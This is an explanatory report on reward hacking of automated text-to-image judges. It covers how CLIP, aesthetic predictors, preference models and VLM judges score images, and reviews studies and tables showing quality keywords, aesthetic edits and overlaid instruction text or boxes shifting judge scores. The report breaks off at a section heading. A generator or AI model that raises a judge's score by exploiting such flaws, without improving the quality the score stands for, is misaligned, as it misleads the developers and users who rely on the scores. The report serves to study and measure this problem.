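# Reward hacking of vision-language image judges through style and aesthetic cues

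## How an automated judge scores a generated image

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Midjourney or DALL-E, is a model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Many generators start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, so the same prompt gives a different picture for each starting noise, and some of these pictures are much better than others. People can judge which ones are good, but they are much slower than the generator. For *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) generated 258,048 images in about 100 hours of processor time, while three human labellers produced 6,371 labels.

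Developers therefore leave most of the sorting to an automated judge, meaning any model that scores a generated image or picks the better of two. Surface cues are features that can shift an image's score without making it a better match for the prompt. Saturated colour, an attractive face or a glossy finish might raise a score in this way. Users have long added quality keywords such as "8k" or "octane render" to their prompts to get a more polished look, and these may sway a judge too. How much these cues and keywords affect a score depends on what the judge receives as input and what its makers trained it to predict.

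### Four designs of judge

The simplest design measures how close a picture lies to its prompt. It rests on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushed the embeddings of a picture and its own caption to point the same way, and those of mismatched pairs to point apart, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings works as a measure of fit. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned that into a score:

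CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the embedding of the text and v is the embedding of the image. Raw cosines ran from about 0 to about 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 only stretches them over the range from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. Hessel and colleagues meant the score for grading captions of a given photograph. People who work on image generators instead hold the text fixed and grade the image.

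This formula uses no human ratings of beauty, but web captions presumably name styles as well as objects, so the look of a picture may still affect the cosine. CLIP's better-known weakness is with word order. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) explains that CLIP can confuse "The moon is over the cow" with "The cow is over the moon" because its training only required it to tell the right caption from a small set of unrelated ones, which it could usually do by recognising the main objects.

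An aesthetic predictor drops the prompt altogether. The most widely used one comes from LAION, a non-profit that compiles open image datasets, and Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how it works. It takes the CLIP embedding v of the image, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

score(v) = w · v + b

The weights w and the constant b are fitted to people's ratings of how much they liked an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. The first version used 5,000 rated images. The second used about 176,000 ratings of generated images, about 250,000 photographs from an online photo contest, and 15,000 logos. Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, some of which predicted the ratings with slightly less error, but he kept the linear model because its rankings looked best to him. The score does not depend on the prompt, so an attractive photograph of a cat gets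 the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a fire engine.

Preference models learn from choices instead of ratings. A person looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one, and the model has to assign scores r that would explain the pick. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two images have equal scores, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 0.88. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the images people picked, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs, where r is an image's score. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model this way on 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Their model combines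 image and text features from BLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and reduces them to one score.

PickScore, from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, looks different on paper. Its score is the inner product of a text embedding and an image embedding from a retrained CLIP, times a constant T:

s(x, y) = T · E_txt(x) · E_img(y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the image. Kirstain and colleagues turn the two scores into a probability with a softmax, e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^s(A) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Their training data also allow ties, which count as half a win for each image.

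*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule but replaces CLIP with a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text together. Its judge outputs a spread with each score, and the Bradley-Terry probability is averaged over the spreads for both images. This is meant to stop the model from treating every human pick as equally certain, since annotators disagree and make mistakes.

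In all these versions, the training data record which image won but not why. An image that won because it showed the right number of dogs is recorded the same way as one that won for its lighting, so nobody can tell from a PickScore value how much of it reflects prompt match and how much reflects visual appeal. The value also has no natural zero, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every image for a prompt changes none of them.

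The remaining design takes a general-purpose VLM and simply asks it about the picture. One way is to have it write down a number. *Unified Thinker* (2026), for instance, uses a VLM that writes marks of 0, 1 or 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, and takes their mean. The other way avoids written numbers. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), the paper behind VQAScore, puts the question "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." A VLM produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes":

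score = P("Yes" | image, question)

Lin, who invented this method, argues that it gives finer scores than asking a VLM to write a number out of 100, because VLMs often write something like 90 for most images whether or not they match the prompt. His argument concerns the models of 2024. *DEPICT* (2026) still includes the method's question, unchanged, as one term of a newer score, and Bhatnagar uses the question too.

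These families overlap. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) groups the judges it compares against into CLIP-based and scalar models, fine-tuned VLMs, and VLMs that are prompted without fine-tuning, either to compare two images or to grade one at a time. It puts HPSv3 with the fine-tuned VLMs, but this report counts it as a preference model because of its training objective.

### What people do with the scores

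The most obvious use of an automated judge is to rank image generators. Xu and colleagues ran 100 user prompts through six generators and ranked the generators themselves by looking at the images. ImageReward produced exactly the same order, while CLIP's order had a correlation of only 0.60 with the human ranking, though six generators is a small sample. Aesthetic predictors are also used to evaluate generators. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study that measured a generator's aesthetics by the share of its images scoring above 6.5 on the LAION predictor.

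Researchers also use judges to select training data for image generators and other judges. Schuhmann ran the predictor over 2.37 billion web images with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and only 625,000 reached 6.5. The first Stable Diffusion was trained on the images that scored 5 or more. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to select photographs to represent the highest quality in a dataset for training another judge, so the predictor's taste influenced that judge's training examples. They kept the best-scoring 10% in each category, 57,759 photographs in all.

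Then there is best-of-N selection: generate N images for one prompt, score them all, keep the highest. It needs no training, only more computing per picture. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images per prompt from 5 starting noises and 20 prompt templates, one of which wrapped the user's words in "breathtaking" and "award-winning, professional, highly detailed". Human raters preferred PickScore's choice to that of plain CLIP in 71.3% of cases and to the aesthetic predictor's choice in 85.1%. (The raters were friends and colleagues of the authors.)

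Choosing the template whose images score highest is a crude way of optimizing prompts for the score. A developer can do this more thoroughly by training a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's prompt before the generator receives it, to produce wording that leads to high-scoring images.

Finally, the score can be used to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes images, the judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains this way with four separate VLM judges, one each for prompt match, aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness. Xu and colleagues used the score from ImageReward more directly. At a randomly chosen step near the end of denoising, they computed how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score, then adjusted the weights to raise it. They also kept the generator's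 original training objective in the mix to prevent overfitting to the judge. A related method adjusts the starting noise for a single image instead of the weights. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) use it in *Bias at the End of the Score* to find out how optimizing for different judges' scores changes an image.

### A biased judge is only half of reward hacking

A judge is biased if it gives glossy images higher scores when gloss has nothing to do with what it is supposed to measure. A tester can find this bias without training anything, by scoring pairs of images that differ only in gloss. The bias may do harm on its own, for example by putting the wrong generator at the top of a leaderboard. But it is a property of the scoring rule, and nothing exploits it until some process optimizes for the score.

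*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy for the real goal in a way that worsens performance on that goal. Here, it is more useful to define it slightly more widely, as raising the judge's score through the judge's flaws while the quality that the score stands for falls or fails to improve. This requires something that pushes the score up, such as a training run, a prompt rewriter, best-of-N selection, or a developer who keeps adjusting a generator until it climbs a leaderboard.

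To show reward hacking, a study needs a measure of real quality that does not share the judge's flaws, and such a measure is hard to find. Bhatnagar had one VLM pick the best of 16 images from an ordinary generator and compared the picks with single images from a version trained by reinforcement learning. People scored the picks 5.5 percentage points lower. A second VLM's grades for the same images showed no gap, because it passed more of the first VLM's mistakes. The two VLMs came from different model families, but both contained a language model from the Qwen3 series. An object detector, the same kind of judge as the one used in training, showed a gap nearly twice as large as the one people saw.

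### Two routes from a keyword to the score

Kirstain and colleagues quote a user prompt that asks for a photo of a bicycle and then adds "detailed, 8k uhd, dslr, high quality, film grain, Fujifilm XT3". Those extra words can reach a judge in two ways.

Style keywords in the prompt can affect the score by changing the image. Adding "8k uhd" makes the generator produce a sharper or more dramatic image, which the judge then scores. This works even when the only text the judge receives is "photo of a bicycle". An aesthetic predictor takes no text, so keywords can affect its score only through the image.

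Keywords can also affect the score through the text. If the judge receives the long prompt, its score may change even when the image is identical. In the PickScore formula, adding keywords shifts the text embedding by some amount d, so the score of an image y changes by T · d · E_img(y), which can be positive or negative. The gap between two images A and B changes by T · d · (E_img(A) − E_img(B)), which favors whichever image lies further in the direction of d. If adding "8k" shifts the embedding towards glossy images, which would have to be tested, then glossy images gain score relative to others.

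With a yes/no judge, adding style words to the text changes the question. "Does this figure show a bicycle?" becomes "Does this figure show a bicycle, 8k, award winning?" It isn't clear what the correct answer would be, and the VLM's probability of "yes" could well drop.

An experimenter can isolate the first route by changing the generator's prompt while still giving the judge the original one, and the second by keeping the image fixed and changing only the judge's text. If both the generator's prompt and the judge's text change, the comparison measures the combined effect of the two routes.

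### When a preference for polish is a mistake

Whether it is an error to favour sharp, well-lit, glossy images depends on what the judge is meant to measure. The LAION predictor estimates how much people would like a picture, so if people like gloss, a high score for gloss is correct, and any objection is to the choice of judge. The VQAScore question is only about content, so it is an error if a sharper picture of the same badly placed objects gets a higher probability of "yes".

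Preference models fall in between. Ma and colleagues asked their annotators to weigh aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence together, while Kirstain and colleagues let users pick the image they preferred. Both tasks allow some credit for polish, and the disagreement is over how much faithfulness to the prompt a judge should give up for it. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP did, at times at the expense of faithfulness. Whether each of those choices was a mistake depends on which image the user would have picked. Because these judges learn from human choices, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) predicts that they will inherit the raters' biases.

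Averaging the marks can also favor looks over prompt match, even when every mark is accurate. Two of the three marks in *Unified Thinker* concern how the picture looks. A picture that fully matches the prompt but looks ordinary might get 2, 1 and 1, a mean of 1.33, while one that only partly matches but looks superb might get 1, 2 and 2, a mean of 1.67. The naturalness judge in *WeLM-Image* checks for plastic or over-smoothed textures and implausibly even lighting, so not every kind of polish earns credit from every judge.

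### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a judge is supposed to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, but in fact computes

score = match + 0.6 × polish

If the judge's score is match plus 0.6 times polish, image A, with match 0.9 and polish 0.2, scores 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. Image B, with match 0.7 and polish 0.6, scores 0.7 + 0.36 = 1.06, so it wins despite its worse match. B has 0.2 less match than A but 0.4 more polish, so the two tie at 1.00 when the weight on polish is 0.5, and B wins at any higher weight.

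How often the judge prefers the image with the worse match depends on how much the samples vary in match and in polish. Suppose the two vary independently and normally across images, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for match and 0.20 for polish, as they might for a generator that nearly always draws the right things but with very uneven finish. Polish then contributes 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 to the spread of the scores and match contributes 0.05, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.13. Between two random images, the one with the worse match wins about 37% of the time. If match instead has a standard deviation of 0.20 and polish 0.05, that falls to about 5%.

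Drawing more samples makes the first case worse. With two pictures, the better match still wins 63% of the time. With many, the best match has to outscore many others that match almost as well, and one of those is likely to be exceptionally polished. The expected gains over a single random picture are as follows.

| Images to choose from | Gain in polish of the chosen image | Gain in match of the chosen image | Gain in match if the judge measured match alone |
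|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.020 | 0.051 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.034 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.045 | 0.117 |

The chosen image's match still rises slowly as N grows, but selection mostly favors polish, so the match falls further behind what a judge unaffected by polish would have found. For match to fall as N grows, polish and match have to work against each other, for instance because elaborate lighting hides some of the objects that the user asked for. With these spreads, the threshold is a correlation of about −0.42. If the correlation is more negative than that, every extra sample lowers the winner's expected match while its score keeps rising.

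## What quality keywords do to the score

### Where the keywords come from

Quality keywords came into use in 2021 and 2022, with the first widely available text-to-image tools. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) calls them "quality boosters". Its example starts from "painting of an exploding heart" and adds "highly detailed, eclectic, fiery, vfx, rendered in octane, postprocessing, 8k". *Prompting AI Art* (2023) also lists "trending on artstation" and "unreal engine".

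Taken literally, most of these phrases have little to do with the request. ArtStation is a portfolio site for digital artists, Octane and Unreal Engine are programs that render three-dimensional scenes, and "8k" is a screen resolution that a generator cannot reach just because the prompt includes the word. The phrases probably work because web captions like "octane render" tend to accompany glossy, carefully lit pictures, so a generator trained on such pairs draws that kind of picture when a prompt contains the phrase. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Preference Score v2* that a generator that never saw ArtStation images in training may not respond to the word. They also report that in DiffusionDB, a large public collection of user prompts, about 28.5% of the prompts contained "artstation" and about 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski.

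People seem to like the images that quality keywords produce. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2022) searched the 100 most popular keywords from the Stable Diffusion chat server for the combination that people found most attractive. Stable Diffusion generated four images per keyword set for each of 60 plain descriptions. Crowd workers saw the description without the keywords and picked the better-looking of two sets of four images. A genetic algorithm then proposed the next keyword set by recombining the best sets so far and making random changes. After 56 sets, the best one had an average rank of 43.6, where 56 is the top. The 15 most popular keywords averaged 14.25, and no keywords at all averaged 3.5. These three ranked in the same order on 12 descriptions that the search had not used.

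The best set had thirteen terms, among them "octane render", "dramatic lighting" and "trending on artstation". But the keyword with the most influence on the rankings was "colorful background", which describes something visible rather than quality in general. The workers judged only how good the pictures looked, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the keywords made the pictures less faithful to the description.

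Xu and colleagues do have ratings of how well images match their prompts, from the people who labelled ImageReward's training data. They trained a text classifier to sort the phrases in each prompt into content, style and "function", meaning phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed". Ratings of prompt match, fidelity and overall satisfaction all generally rose with the share of function phrases. But this compares different prompts, and a prompt made up mostly of function phrases specifies fewer things that the generator could get wrong. Xu and colleagues also observed that a high share of function phrases can make the main object disappear, which they offer as a reason why malformed bodies became less common in those images.

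### Scoring elaborated images against the original prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, tested how adding detail and style terms to a prompt changes a judge's score. They drew 800 prompts at random from DiffusionDB and from COCO Captions, a set of short descriptions of photographs, and had language models add these terms to each. Six generators made images from both versions. The judges scored all the images against the original prompt, so any change in the score had to come from the image.

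Their supplement gives an example of the refinement, starting from the prompt "A dog doing weights, epic oil painting." A small language model trained on image prompts first appends stock terms, including "octane render", "8k", "trending on artstation" and "baroque style". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger language model, then writes a short description, drops the stock terms that clash with it and merges the rest into a prompt of at most 50 words. In this case Claude removed "octane render", which makes little sense for an oil painting, but kept "8K". The final prompt begins "A muscular dog lifting weights in a gym" and keeps the oil painting. It also includes "Dramatic angle, Rembrandt lighting, ornate details", an "exquisite gradient background" and "cinematic post-processing", and it ends with "High-quality, 8K resolution".

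The table shows the average scores that Ba and colleagues report for CLIP. For three other judges, it shows the changes calculated from Ba and colleagues' averages.

| Generator | CLIP, original prompt | CLIP, refined prompt | Change in CLIP | Change in PickScore | Change in ImageReward | Change in aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 0.336 | 0.309 | −8.0% | −0.294 | −0.266 | +0.285 |
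| SDXL | 0.367 | 0.338 | −7.9% | −0.064 | −0.032 | +0.411 |
| SD3.5-Turbo | 0.340 | 0.326 | −4.1% | −0.022 | −0.041 | +0.225 |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | 0.356 | 0.334 | −6.2% | −0.097 | −0.083 | +0.301 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349 | 0.335 | −4.0% | −0.082 | −0.081 | +0.252 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 | 0.326 | −2.1% | −0.122 | −0.015 | +0.204 |

Every judge that reads the prompt scored the refined images lower on average for every generator, but the aesthetic predictor, which receives only the image, scored them higher. A prompt rewriter rewarded for both CLIP match and aesthetic score, like the one in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), could therefore still increase its reward by adding quality keywords. The six rows are not fully independent, because all six generators used the same 800 prompts.

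How large are these falls? For CLIP they are substantial, since the six generators' averages on the original prompts only range from 0.333 to 0.367. PickScore's falls come to between 0.1% and 1.4%, but a percentage doesn't mean much for a score with no natural zero. (ImageReward's average for SD1.5 went from 0.188 to −0.078, which would be a fall of 141%.)

PickScore's averages here are between 20 and 22. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so these values must already include the constant T, and the Bradley-Terry rule converts the difference between two of them directly into a probability. At the average gap for SD1.5, PickScore gives the refined image a 43% chance of winning against the original. For the five newer generators, the chance is between 47% and 49%. PickScore therefore barely separates the two images on the newer generators, and the claim that judges give lower scores to rich detail fits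 CLIP much better than it fits PickScore.

### Whether the lower scores were mistakes

CLIP is supposed to measure how well an image matches its prompt, so its lower scores are mistakes only if the refined images still showed what the original prompt asked for. Ba and colleagues say they did, because the language model had filtered out irrelevant and conflicting terms. But that filtering applied to the prompts, not the images, and a generator can easily miss part of a long prompt. SD1.5, the oldest of the six generators, had the largest fall on every judge that reads text, with its BLIP matching score falling from 0.697 to 0.575. Some of that fall may be correct scoring of images that left out part of the request.

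With a stronger generator, the loss is probably small. Ba and colleagues had experts check 1,000 items from a larger collection made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the same kind of refinement. The experts found that 97% of the prompts and 95% of the images met the requirements.

Judging PickScore and ImageReward requires knowing whether people preferred the refined images, but Ba and colleagues report no human ratings of these pairs. Crowd workers in Pavlichenko and Ustalov's study preferred images made with keywords, but those images came from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

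It is also hard to say how much of the effect comes from quality keywords. The refined dog prompt adds muscles, a gym and a new background, which are all content. Some of the original prompts also had quality keywords already. One that Ba and colleagues show includes "photorealistic, high end design, 8 k". They measured the effect of elaborating a prompt in general. Measuring the keywords alone would require adding only "8k, octane render" to prompts that contain no such terms.

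### Why extra detail might lower a cosine

Ba and colleagues explain the fall by splitting the information in an image v into two parts, given a prompt t:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

The first part, I(v;t), is the mutual information, meaning what the image and the prompt have in common. The second, I(v|t), is whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the brushwork or the light in the gym. They then write the CLIP score as

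CLIP(v,t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Extra detail in an image raises I(v) in the denominator, whether or not that detail is in the prompt. Suppose, in invented units, that the prompt contains 10 units of information and a plain image contains 12, of which 8 are shared with the prompt. The score is 8 / √(10 × 12) = 0.73. A richer image contains 20 units and shares 9 of them with the prompt. It has more of what the user asked for but scores only 9 / √(10 × 20) = 0.64.

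In this formula, the score falls when the shared part grows by a smaller factor than the square root of the total. Ba and colleagues say it falls when the unshared part grows faster than the shared part, but that isn't quite enough. For example, if the shared part goes from 4 to 8 and the unshared part from 4 to 9, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.61. Once the image contains everything in the prompt, the shared part can't grow any more. The formula then reduces to √(I(t) / I(v)), and every further detail lowers the score.

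In the table, SD1.5's score fell the most and FLUX.1-dev's the least, although this reasoning suggests that the best generators should have the largest falls, because their images already contain most of what the prompt asks for. Perhaps refinement changed SD1.5's images more, or perhaps they really did match the original prompt less well.

The first equation is a standard identity in information theory, where textbooks usually write H for the total and for the unshared part. The second is a heuristic, which Ba and colleagues state with an approximation sign and do not derive. It has the form of a cosine, an overlap divided by two lengths, with amounts of information in place of the lengths. But CLIP compares two learned vectors, and its design doesn't tie either one to the amount of information in a picture. Ba and colleagues also say that CLIP's training makes its encoders extract only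 the minimal information that tells images apart by their captions. An image encoder that did this perfectly would discard unmentioned brushwork before CLIP computed the cosine, so the brushwork couldn't lower the score.

CLIP's training objective does have a firmer link to mutual information. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score that minimises the training loss is

log( p(t|v) / p(t) ) + constant

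where p(t|v) is the probability that picture v comes with caption t. On this account, a detailed picture gets a lower score if people would be less likely to give it the short caption. A web picture of a muscular dog in a dramatically lit gym would probably have a caption that mentions more than a dog doing weights. This also predicts that extra detail lowers the score, but the reason is how people write captions, and there is no square root involved. One could test it by scoring the refined images against the refined prompts, in which case the fall should shrink or disappear. Real CLIP models only approximate this ideal, so it is a reason to expect some penalty for detail and says little about its size.

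### PickScore's 75% preference for refined images

Another table by Ba and colleagues seems to contradict the first result. To build a dataset called Pick-High, they refined 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, and used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate an image from each. Pick-a-Pic and Pick-High together give three images per prompt: one that a user rejected (I1), one that the user preferred (I2), and the new image from the refined prompt (I3). The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each judge scored the supposedly better image higher. ICT and HP are new judges that Ba and colleagues trained.

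| Judge | Chosen image above rejected image | Refined image above chosen image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 |
| ICT multiplied by HP | 66.4 | 100 |

PickScore ranked the refined image above the chosen one about 75% of the time, even though refinement had slightly lowered PickScore's scores in the earlier test. This is probably because different generators made the two images. Pick-a-Pic's images come from four models, and Wu and colleagues say that datasets of its generation mainly contain images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. The refined images all come from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer model.

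We can roughly separate the effects of the generator and the prompt refinement using the earlier averages, if SD1.5 represents the older generators and SD3.5-Large-Turbo the newer one. On the original prompts, switching to the newer generator raises PickScore by 1.26, and refining the prompt then lowers it by 0.10. The same two steps change CLIP by +0.020 and −0.022. These nearly cancel, which is consistent with CLIP's 52.8% being close to chance. ImageReward fits less well, because the two steps raise it by 0.77 in total, which is hard to reconcile with only 58%.

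So the 75% probably reflects mainly a preference for a newer generator. The comparison within each generator is better evidence on refinement, and there PickScore shows a slight preference in the opposite direction.

### Judges trained to put the refined image first

Ba and colleagues designed ICT (for "image-contained-text") and HP ("high preference") so that detail would no longer cost an image points. ICT is a CLIP model retrained to predict a capped score. For the two Pick-a-Pic images, the training target is

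min( CLIP(image, prompt) / θ, 1 )

where θ is a threshold. An image that matches well enough gets full marks, and extra detail can't take it below them. An additional rule keeps the rejected image's target from exceeding the chosen one's. The refined image does not go through this formula at all, and its target is always 1. HP sees only the image, and it learns to score the refined image above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, each by a margin of 0.2. Multiplying the two gives a combined judge.

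A Pick-a-Pic user ranked the chosen image above the rejected one. Ba and colleagues ranked the refined image above both, but don't report asking people whether it was better than the chosen one. The experts who reviewed 1,000 items checked whether the refined prompts and images met the requirements, not whether the refined image was better.

Their user study gives some indirect support. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on the new judges' scores, and ten annotators compared its images with those of the untrained model on 300 prompts. The HP-trained version won 70.9% of the comparisons, and the ICT-trained version won 56.2%. So people mostly liked what HP rewarded, at least in this generator. But the study included no images from refined prompts, so it can't confirm the ranking that HP learned from.

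The 100% accuracy is suspicious. Wu and colleagues found that annotators comparing images from two different generators agreed about 62% to 93% of the time, depending on the pair. If the labels for the refined images had come from human choices, no judge should get every case right. The refined images probably all share some feature that identifies them, possibly the look of the added style terms or of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

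The test with six generators suggests that HP learned mostly from differences between generators. When the same generator made both images, refinement raised the average HP score by only 0.002 to 0.013, although HP was trained with a target margin of 0.2. Switching from SD1.5 to SDXL with the same prompts raised the score by 0.100. If HP had mainly learned the look of the keywords, refinement should have raised the score much more. HP may still have learned a little of that look, since the gains were positive for all six generators. ICT's average rose for five generators and fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.939, for SD3.5-Large-Turbo.

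On pairs where users chose the winner, the new judges are about as accurate as plain CLIP. PickScore is much more accurate on these pairs, although training on Pick-a-Pic gives it an advantage. Ba and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.8% for the combined judge and 79.0% for PickScore, but the combined judge's entire lead comes from pairs where the researchers chose the winner themselves.

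Ba and colleagues address the worry that ICT simply rewards ornament by showing that a generator trained on it still draws clean shapes for prompts such as "single green triangle, minimalist geometric element". This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is only a handful of pictures. They also warn that existing judges push strong generators towards sparse, plain images, but their own run with PickScore doesn't fit that very well. They describe the generator trained on PickScore as adding detail while distorting style and colour. Its average aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.92, the highest of any version they trained.

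### Adding keywords to the text a judge reads

Everything so far concerns keywords that change the image. There is much less evidence on what happens when the keyword is added to the judge's text and the image stays the same. An easy test would be to score a plain picture of a bicycle and a glossy one against "photo of a bicycle", then add "8k, octane render" to the text and see whether the gap between their scores changes. There seems to be no published test of this with "8k" or a similar quality keyword.

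Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, come closest to testing quality keywords, though they used style words. They scored each image twice with HPSv2.1, once with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with "CG Render", and used the difference as a measure of realism. The measure fell from 0.463 for images from FLUX.1-dev to 0.414 after a reinforcement-learning run that, by their account, often made the images too glossy. The share of images that annotators rated excellent for realism also fell, from 8.2% to 5.3%.

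This suggests that the words in the text can change which images HPSv2.1 scores higher, although the agreement with people was loose. For FLUX trained with Xu and colleagues' method, the measure rose slightly, to 0.470, while the share of excellent ratings for realism fell to 5.5%.

Shen and colleagues used style words in the judge's text to steer the training of a generator. Words that appeared more often in the judge's training prompts worked better. "Painting", the most frequent, gave the best results, and the rarer "Cyberpunk" had a weaker effect.

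If the same holds for quality keywords, their effect should depend on which prompts a judge was trained on. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts before collecting human choices for HPSv2, partly because the style words often contradicted each other. One prompt, for example, asked for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. The rewriting also made names of platforms and artists less frequent. ImageReward was trained on DiffusionDB prompts that still contained phrases such as "8k". The dataset behind the first version of HPS also kept such phrases, and *Human Preference Score* (2023) shows one of its prompts, "car design sketch art station, octane render 8 k". Adding "8k" to the text would therefore probably change ImageReward's score more than HPSv2's, but this is only a guess, and the two models also differ in architecture.

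A keyword can also fail to reach the judge. CLIP processes at most 77 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and ignores the rest. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the captions of 22,000 images but not the images themselves. The median cosine fell from 0.303 to 0.294. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of cases the altered part lay beyond CLIP's limit, so the score did not change. These alterations were not quality keywords, but the limit applies to any text. Users often put quality keywords at the end, so an "8k" after a hundred-word prompt would not affect the score.

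## Changing an image's appearance but not its content

Ba and colleagues' refined prompts changed both the content and the appearance of the images. A cleaner way to test appearance alone is to edit a finished image and have the same judge score it again. If the edit doesn't change the objects, a judge scoring how well the image matches the prompt should give the same score.

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on nine VLM judges. Five came from OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3, which reasons before it answers. The other four were open models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and three versions of LLaVA.

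### The FRAME benchmark

Hwang and colleagues built FRAME, a set of 500 images with 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. For each image, they randomly picked a few concepts, such as an animal, a number, a background and an action, and had GPT-4o turn them into an instruction. One instruction was for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. They often altered the instruction before giving it to DALL-E 3, perhaps to four flamingos in a rainforest, so that many images would not match the original. Two of the authors scored the match from 1 to 5, and the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 across the five domains. The average score was 2.57, which leaves plenty of room for a judge to score the images too high.

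They then edited the images in eight ways. Three edits are aesthetic: a change in brightness, a gamma correction (which mostly shifts the mid-tones) and a beauty filter for faces. The other five add the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, the whole instruction, a black border, or hand-drawn boxes around the main objects.

The judges scored each image from 0 to 5 and were instructed to consider "quality, coherence, and relevance", while the human annotators had scored only how well the image matched the text. A judge that gives an aesthetic edit, such as better lighting, a slightly higher score may therefore just be following its instructions. No one scored the edited images by hand, so we don't know whether people would think the edits made them look better.

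The table shows the average change in each judge's score, in points, calculated from the averages that Hwang and colleagues report for each domain. They report the changes as percentages, which make small changes look large when a judge's average score is low. GPT-4o's average for the animal pictures was 0.67, so a gain of 0.1 would count as 15%. The results for boxes cover four domains because the outdoor scenes have no objects to draw boxes around. The results for the beauty filter cover only the pictures of people.

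| Judge | Original score | Brightness | Gamma | Beauty filter | Border | Whole instruction | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.03 | +0.07 | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.27 | +0.47 |
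| o3 | 1.59 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.82 | +0.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.64 | +0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.04 | +0.82 | −0.11 |

### Aesthetic edits had small effects

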